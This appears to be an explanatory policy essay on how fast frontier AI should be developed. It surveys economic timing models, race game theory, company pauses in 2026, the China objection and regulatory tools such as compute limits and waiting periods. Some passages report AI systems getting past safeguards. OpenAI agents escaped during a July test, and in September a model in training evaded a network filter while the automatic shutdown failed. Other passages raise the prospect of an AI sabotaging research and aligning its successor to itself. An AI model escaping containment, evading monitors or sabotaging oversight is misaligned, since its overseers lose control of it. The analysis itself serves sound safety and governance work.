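The left side is the extra output the sector would get now. *Q* is the quality of a technology, with *N* for new and *O* for old, and *α* is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology. It is the product of the current probability that the technology is disastrous (*μ*), the rate at which a disaster would arrive (*λ*), the chance that the sector can't switch back (*η*) and the value of everything the sector would lose from then on. That value depends on the damage *d*, the growth rates *g* and the discount rate *ρ*, which is how much less people value output for each year further in the future.

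Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the adopting sectors would be unable to stop using the technology. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the estimated probability to about 8%. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, it should take almost 60.

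Acemoglu and Lensman reach the surprising conclusion that a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. They assume the damage grows with the technology's power, so a system that improves faster could also do more harm. Also, when growth is fast compared with the discount rate, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. In the journal version (2024), they say slightly more cautiously that faster growth slows the best rate of adoption if the damages are large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

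Two further assumptions make waiting attractive here. The first is that nobody dies for lack of the new technology, so delay only postpones output. The second is that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learned mainly by using it, caution would slow their learning, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that trying it out in a few sectors might then make sense.

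They also give governments a reason to get involved. A company that pays for only part of the damage it causes will adopt the technology too early, and the sectors where it does the most harm may adopt it first. Taxes could correct this if officials knew the likely damage in each sector. A cruder alternative is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a good enough record elsewhere. That would delay the use of AI in those sectors, but companies could still develop more capable systems.

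### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might wait for a better surgeon but could die first. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because people who don't play it are safe.

In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching immediately is better than never launching if the risk of extinction is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

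A second model allows for waiting. The best delay is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

where *p₀* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in the large brackets is 1 or less, there should be no delay. The table gives some of Bostrom's results for safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row after the first adds an assumption to the one above it.

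| Assumption | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years of life lose some value | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

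Discounting future years makes waiting more attractive because it reduces the value of the longer life a launch might bring. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth only about 1.8 times as much as an expected 40. If the only choice is to launch now or never, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%. But if the launch would also make life much better, an impatient person wants that improvement soon, so a higher discount rate can shorten the best delay.

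The last row introduces curvature, this time in the value of a long life. Bostrom uses a mild value of 0.26, which on the standard formula makes a life 35 times as long worth about 14 times as much. He also discusses a stronger version, the "full cup" view, on which living much past 70 adds little. That view would justify much longer delays. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks people undervalue great age only on account of the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

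Bostrom's assumed death rate is more questionable than his ethical assumptions. He converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. That would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. Most people alive today are decades from death, so a constant rate exaggerates how many would die during a short delay. If his formula used 0.8%, the rate implied by his daily figure, the eight-month delay in the table would become almost 11 years. The correct delay would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged. Even so, his finding that delays should usually be short depends heavily on this simplification.

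Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time before anyone can build a superintelligent system from a pause between building it and putting it to wide use. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it and use it to help them. In one scenario, the system is five years away, the risk today is 20%, and safety work progresses by 5% a year until the system exists, then speeds up. The best pause before wide use in that case is about nine months. If people could also choose how soon to build the system, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build it at once and pause for 1.3 years.

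If developers can keep a finished system contained while they study it, Bostrom's argument supports speeding up development and pausing later. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test in July, which is a reason to doubt that developers can do this. The argument also depends on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than demonstrates.

He also points out that the best launch date differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch and may not survive a long delay, whereas a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore usually shorten the delay. Jones similarly finds that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble for extra consumption, because they gain more from it.

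Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong in practice. For example, it might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security might push the work into military programmes. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, headed his summary of the paper in the newsletter *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". That turns an argument with many conditions into a recommendation, although Clark adds in the next line of the heading that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

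### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's paper counts only people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts the future generations who would never exist if humanity died out, and it can give a completely different answer about whether delay is worthwhile.

Suppose that, in the worked example, extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents future lives. The loss from a year's delay is still 0.8%, but each reduction in risk is worth ten times as much. The best delay rises from 4.6 years to about 16. With a starting risk of 2%, it rises from zero to about eight years. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

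The other dangers that McAleese describes limit how long a delay is worthwhile. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and superintelligence would remove that risk. Waiting then threatens future generations too. However much weight we give them, the best delay in the example never exceeds about 15 years, when safety work is reducing the AI risk by only 0.1 percentage points a year.

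Jones finds that caring more about the future can make people more or less cautious, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With *γ* at 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all the later generations would live longer too. Part of the reason is that Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example without that growth, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. Both figures compare AI now with no AI ever. If a short delay would reduce the risk, future people would lose very little by it, since nearly all of them would be born after the launch anyway.

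Critics have focused on Bostrom's decision to leave out future people. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The description fits the scenarios in which Bostrom would hurry to build a working system, though he would also slow down before using it widely.

A longer dispute took place in the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One commenter objected that the ethical assumption settles the answer in advance, because if only living people matter and only AI can save them from death, then of course they should gamble almost everything on AI. The commenter also said that living people do care about humanity's future, and argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived out their days happily,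 even though little would be wrong with that if only the welfare of existing people counted.

Bostrom replied that voters and governments usually give little weight to people in the distant future, or even to living people in other countries. They spend far more on today's population than on nuclear waste or climate change, and they leave debts to their descendants. He added that philosophers often work out what follows from a position without endorsing it, and that he had written earlier papers from the impersonal view. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out, and complained that Bostrom often states his conclusions without the condition they depend on. For instance, the paper's conclusion calls the comparison with surgery the appropriate one without repeating that condition.

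Bostrom's defence of the method is fair, but the critic is right that it is limited as a guide for governments. Another commenter, citing the researcher Jan Kulveit, noted that one can count only living people and still include their wish for their children and humanity to survive. Even a moderate wish of this kind would lengthen the best delay. In the worked example, the best delay would rise from 4.6 years to about eight if living people together cared as much about humanity's survival as about their own lives, because extinction would then be twice as bad for them.

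## Whether one company or country can slow down alone

Several companies in at least two countries are building frontier AI, and each has to consider what the others will do while it waits. The calculations of the best delay leave this out by assuming that humanity can simply choose one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why developers may race even when all would prefer to slow down together.

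Suppose two developers must each decide whether to slow down or race. The table shows how good each result is for each developer, with the first developer's score first.

| | Second developer slows | Second developer races |
|---|---|---|
| First developer slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First developer races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second developer slows, the first gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If the second races, the first gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for the first developer in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the second. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't solve it, because each developer would gain by breaking the promise.

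Now suppose racing is so dangerous that a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4. A developer that expects its rival to slow does better by slowing too, since 3 beats 2. Mutual slowing is now stable, but so is mutual racing, because 1 still beats 0 when the rival races. This game is a stag hunt, and its outcome depends on whether each developer trusts the other to slow. If *p* is the probability that the rival slows, slowing is worth an average of 3*p* and racing 1 + *p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half.

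Which game the developers are playing depends on how much a lone racer gains by finishing first and how likely its own AI is to harm it. If superintelligence works as intended and gives its first owner lasting power over everyone else, the lone racer gets 4. If the system would probably escape its owner's control, the lone racer gets 2 or less. Developers act on their beliefs about these outcomes, so one that trusts its safety methods may expect a payoff of 4 while a more worried one expects 2. New evidence of danger can change the game only if both sides believe it.

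The payoff for slowing alone could also be higher than 0 if careful conduct attracts staff and customers. Amodei says that good practices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Raising the payoff for slowing alone to 0.5 in the stag hunt would lower the trust needed from one half to one third. But Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi objects that Anthropic is therefore also encouraging others to race to superintelligence.

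Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two developers can keep slowing if they face the same choice repeatedly and can see what the other did. Suppose each slows until the other races, and then races forever. A developer that races first gains 1 point in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). It gains nothing overall by racing if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But if a single round of racing gives one developer a lead the other can never close, as recursive self-improvement might, the other has no later round in which to punish it.

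### Trading safety for speed

Real developers can also cut some precautions and keep others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

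A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the gain is *εse/μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, so the cost is *ε/n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

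$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, two teams would choose complete safety, while five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows its own capability, or if every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

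| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does. But more teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and cutting precautions gains a team relatively little. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

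Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts them to stay ahead.

This finding raises a problem for OpenAI's decision in November to publish its progress on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. OpenAI intended this as a step towards a shared measure of AI progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, publishing such figures could make the race more dangerous. But the teams in that model can't make agreements, and developers that want to agree on a limit need to know how capable each other's systems are. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

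The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. The Hugging Face attack shows that a team can do damage without winning the race, so a large number of careless teams is more worrying than the model implies.

### What happened when companies paused

The leading companies interrupted their own work several times in 2026. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and later reported that it had restarted the run on 28 August.

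In the meantime, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and in mid-August it recorded the most experiments per researcher since it began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The company said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't give a sum. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

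The second OpenAI pause followed an incident on 20 September. An internal model in training was trying to identify a person from a blog when it got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It changed security on its research systems, which are separate from those customers use.

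OpenAI said this pause came "at a real competitive cost". It also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards, which is the trust problem in the stag hunt.

OpenAI's rival Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Days before the August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By early September, it had temporarily changed its own pace, though this doesn't prove that it was following OpenAI's example. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

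Anthropic is postponing pre-training for longer, from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is using the time to protect its models against theft and improve their alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei called the delay substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

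Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a critic of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. But it gives a reason to believe the delay is real. Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed in October before listing its shares, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. Anthropic still released two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but the rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

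Anthropic has also held back finished models. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In his November essay, he claims that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. Tech Trenches also reports a newer hold on the general release of some models until Anthropic has better filters against misuse. Holding back a release costs money, but it may do little to slow the race because the developer can still use the model in its own research.

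These cases show that a company can interrupt some of its training for a few weeks and stay near the front. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could wait for a year. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, a rival that carried on would increase that length by about 6% in 11 days and 27% in six weeks, and would multiply it by eight in a year.

The OpenAI pauses are also a poor test of the prisoner's dilemma because the company was repairing its own security, which it would have had reason to do even without rivals. Anthropic's delay is a better test, but it began too recently to show whether competitors will take advantage of it. The pauses don't prove that the extra time made anyone safer, either. In a separate review this year, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal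 system. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

### The China objection

A law could make every American company slow down together, but it would not bind companies in China. Many opponents of a slowdown therefore argue that China would build superintelligence first, and that this would be worse than the risks of racing. Amodei makes a version of this argument against a pause, though not against a slowdown. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

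How long the United States could wait depends on its lead, and estimates of that lead differ. Amodei says that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, President Trump said in September that the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put it at two years. Each has a position to defend, since Amodei wants a slowdown and strict controls on chip exports to China, while Trump says that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

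A larger lead leaves a country more room to slow down, though Trump treats the lead as a reason not to. If China keeps its present pace, a country that is 12 months ahead can stop completely for a year before China draws level, or continue at half speed for two years. With Amodei's lower figure of six months, those times fall to six months and one year. A six-week delay would use up less than a quarter of even a six-month lead, but the one or two extra years that Amodei would like for safety work could use up the whole lead.

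These sums assume that every month of lead is worth the same. If AI begins to do most of the research, a country that reaches that point a few months early might pull far ahead, so losing even a small lead could matter a great deal. But superintelligence that nobody can control would be dangerous whichever country built it, so the objection is strongest for people who think the winner would probably keep control.

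The objection also assumes that losing to China is worse than racing against it. If a race would probably end in disaster for both countries, mutual racing scores −1 instead of 1, while losing still scores 0. A country whose rival races then does better by slowing down, even alone. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction, which is an enmity of 1 in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, would reject those numbers.

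Amodei wants to slow down while limiting what China can do. He wants democracies to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek safety agreements with China without relaxing its export controls. Zvi doesn't consider the objection very strong, and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if China had to advance the frontier itself instead of following. He also asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If the answer is no, the rivalry with China isn't Amodei's only reason for opposing a pause.

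### Would an American slowdown slow China too?

In a different reply, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of stronger American models, a technique known as distillation, and they can steal algorithms or whole models. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to gain from distillation and theft.

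The effect could be large. Suppose the United States has a six-month lead and halves its speed. If China's speed stays the same, the lead lasts a year. If China also slows to three-quarters of its earlier speed, the lead lasts two years. These speeds are made up, and the real effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from American models. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. The accusation shows that American officials take the problem seriously, but it doesn't measure how much Chinese companies gain.

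An American pause would probably also take time to slow Chinese companies. If their models are six to 12 months behind, they already have six to 12 months of progress to learn from in the best American models. They could keep catching up early in the pause, so a pause of a few weeks might hardly slow them. The effect should grow as they get closer to the frontier and run out of better models to copy.

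For the same reason, China can catch up by copying alone but can't get ahead that way. If Chinese companies depend heavily on American models, a long American slowdown is more likely to end in a tie than in a Chinese victory. If they can make the next advances themselves, they could overtake the United States. The argument therefore depends on Zvi's distinction between following the frontier and pushing it forward.

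Better security complicates the argument. Anthropic is building restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and other companies could do the same. If they succeed, China would lose a source of progress whether or not the United States slows down. The American lead would last longer, but a slowdown would do less to hold China back because Chinese progress would depend less on the American pace. Lifland and colleagues' argument is a good reason to doubt that China would continue at full speed, but not to expect it to stop. They too hope that domestic limits will lead to international ones.

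### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI safety, but they have not agreed to slow down. In May, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, decided to start an official dialogue on AI. When they met again in Washington in September, they established a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House promised the next exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

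Chinese officials welcomed the talks in general terms. On 28 September, just over two weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway for global AI for good and for all". He wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The ministry also said that it "respects the US side's wording", referring to Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. These statements support cooperation on safety but don't commit China to any limit on development.

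Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. One example might be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that current relations allow. He said cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

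If each government learned about the other's accidents through a channel of this kind, both might come to believe that racing is dangerous even for the country that wins. That belief would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The channel can't show whether the other country is secretly racing, and detecting that would take some form of inspection.

Competition over chips continued all the same. On 16 November, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Such restrictions may lengthen the American lead, but they may also increase the hostility that makes a race more dangerous. Three days later, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The US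 Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports.

On the same day, Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). If Chinese leaders believe him, they should expect the United States to race. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the best response to a rival that races is to race too.

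## What a law would restrict and how it would draw the line

If a law bound every American developer, each would know that its domestic rivals had to slow down too, so it would lose less ground by being cautious. Congress would have to specify which systems the law covers, what their developers must do, and who checks compliance. Most proposals combine some of five instruments: a limit on training compute, a capability threshold, a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one, a licence, and evaluators who work inside the companies.

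Sanders and Casar's bill relies mainly on bans and licensing. Amodei has outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. His law would apply only to frontier companies, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. OpenAI published looser principles the same day. In August, Lifland and colleagues had set out four options for domestic regulation, from a simple temporary pause to a legal ceiling on risk.

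### Limits on training compute

A compute limit covers any model whose training takes more than a set number of operations. A developer can calculate that number before training starts from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. A regulator can therefore stop a project without judging how capable or dangerous the model would be. The European Union already uses a compute threshold for a milder purpose. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

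A fixed limit gets weaker over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that needs $C_0$ operations today will need this many after *t* years:

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^{t}}$$

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that needs $10^{25}$ operations today will need about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ in two years. A developer could then obey a limit of $10^{25}$ and still build something that would take $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations today.

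Nobody knows the rate precisely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% confidence interval ran from five to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 down to 1.8. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the factor was about four. Both estimates are older than METR's finding that AI had nearly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic, so the rate may be higher now. If a capability needs $10^{25}$ operations today, the table shows how many it would need later.

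| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | $5.6 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 3-fold | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 5.3-fold | $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ | $6.7 \times 10^{22}$ |

After three years, the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 25. A regulator who wanted to hold capability steady would have to keep lowering the limit without knowing by how much.

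Each cut to the limit would also bring smaller developers under it. Training a model with $10^{25}$ operations takes roughly seven million hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, if it runs at 40% of its top speed. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million. If the cost of the same capability fell threefold each year, it would be about $1.5 million after two years, which many start-ups could afford. A limit on training also misses abilities that a model gains afterwards, such as when a company gives it better tools or lets it reason for longer.

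Lifland and colleagues would regulate how companies divide up their computing power instead of how much they use in one training run. In their example, a company must spend at least 70% of its computing power on answering outside customers' requests and at least 25% on safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including developing better models. Auditors with access to the company's systems would check these percentages. The company would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety work, so it would gain little by using that computing power to get ahead of its rivals. Auditors would therefore not have to decide what counts as safety research, which is often hard to separate from capabilities research.

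These shares would also restrict the company less over time, because five per cent of its computing power can do more as algorithms improve and the company buys more chips. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares. The government could impose their simplest option, a temporary pause, by raising the customers' share to 100%. They see a pause as a stopgap while officials prepare something better.

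### Capability thresholds

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute limits. If a model crossed a threshold and safety had not improved to match, regulators could block its training or deployment. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, possibly CAISSI, a US body that already works with Anthropic on testing. Diario TI points out that Amodei's essay does not specify values for the thresholds.

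Unlike a compute limit, a capability threshold doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient, because it covers a dangerous ability no matter how little compute the developer used. But capability is much harder to measure than compute. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins, but can't test a model's abilities until the model is at least partly trained. Tests may catch a dangerous ability too late, or miss it, if it appears late in training or only when users discover a clever way to prompt the model.

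According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model might pose later. If they are right, a regulator would need to set thresholds well below the dangerous level and accept stopping some harmless models.

OpenAI wants "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold. At the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, since more capable models have become harder to monitor.

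OpenAI doesn't propose a figure for any limit or say who would enforce one. It says shared standards should keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. Without enforcement, though, a company could gain by breaking the standards, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, which it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ", together with other evaluations. A language model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its perplexity on a text of *N* tokens is

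$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as though it had been guessing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

Perplexity is useful within one company because it usually falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power. It can therefore show progress before a model gains any obvious new skill.

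Comparisons between companies are less reliable, partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of $2^{-600}$. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their perplexities are $2^{6}$, or 64, and $2^{4}$, or 16. The second model looks far better, although it predicts the passage no better than the first. A regulator could correct this by measuring prediction per character instead of per token.

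Choosing the test text would be harder. A model does better on text that resembles its training data, and best on text it has already seen, but companies keep most of their training data secret. A company could also report very different figures depending on which version of a model it tested, because teaching a model to be a helpful assistant often makes it worse at predicting ordinary text.

Perplexity is also a poor measure for a limit defined relative to human ability. Even fairly small language models of the early 2020s predicted the next word of ordinary web text better than people did, and they were nowhere near superintelligent. A regulator would still need other tests to find out what a given perplexity means in practice. Amodei nevertheless welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common yardstick, according to Diario TI.

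### Waiting periods

Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement would apply once a developer had a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". The developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using that model to improve future frontier models, but could use it for safety work in the meantime. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei calls a waiting period a promising way to prevent full recursive self-improvement while allowing ordinary uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data.

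Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer wait. Companies could automate AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They suggest this partly to delay the moment when an AI could sabotage research and align the next model to itself.

These waits differ greatly. Suppose models improve smoothly, and the length of task they can complete doubles every four months. The table compares the length of task that the best permitted model and the company's newest model could complete.

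| Wait | Who proposes or uses it | Task length compared with newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic, for itself | 92% |
| 60 days | Amodei, for a law | 71% |
| 90 days | Amodei, for a law | 60% |
| Nine months | Lifland and colleagues | 21% |

None of these waiting periods sets a maximum speed for AI progress. The permitted models keep improving, so AI-led research can still accelerate, though later than it otherwise would. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, calls Amodei's waiting periods "too fast" and says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams.

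A company could also evade the rule by training a series of slightly better models, none significantly more capable than the one before, or by describing capabilities research as safety research. To catch this, the agency would have to know what the company's AI agents were doing, which is difficult when tens of thousands of them are working at once.

The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's own wait could grow over time. Häggström criticises Amodei for refusing to adopt the longer wait until competitors do. Whether or not that refusal is morally right, it is a reason to write the longer wait into law.

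### Licences to train or release

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it trains a model, before it releases one, or both. Sanders and Casar's proposal would require companies to submit plans to a new government department before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

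Amodei's version seems to let companies proceed unless regulators stop them. Government agencies or licensed private testers would check models for biological, cybersecurity and national security dangers and for the risk of losing control of them. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found an unacceptable risk. Whether developers need a licence matters most when the evidence is unclear, because without that requirement they can carry on until officials find a problem instead of waiting until officials are satisfied.

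A licence that covered only public release would not prevent escapes like the one at OpenAI in July. Amodei would require companies to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and to report serious incidents.

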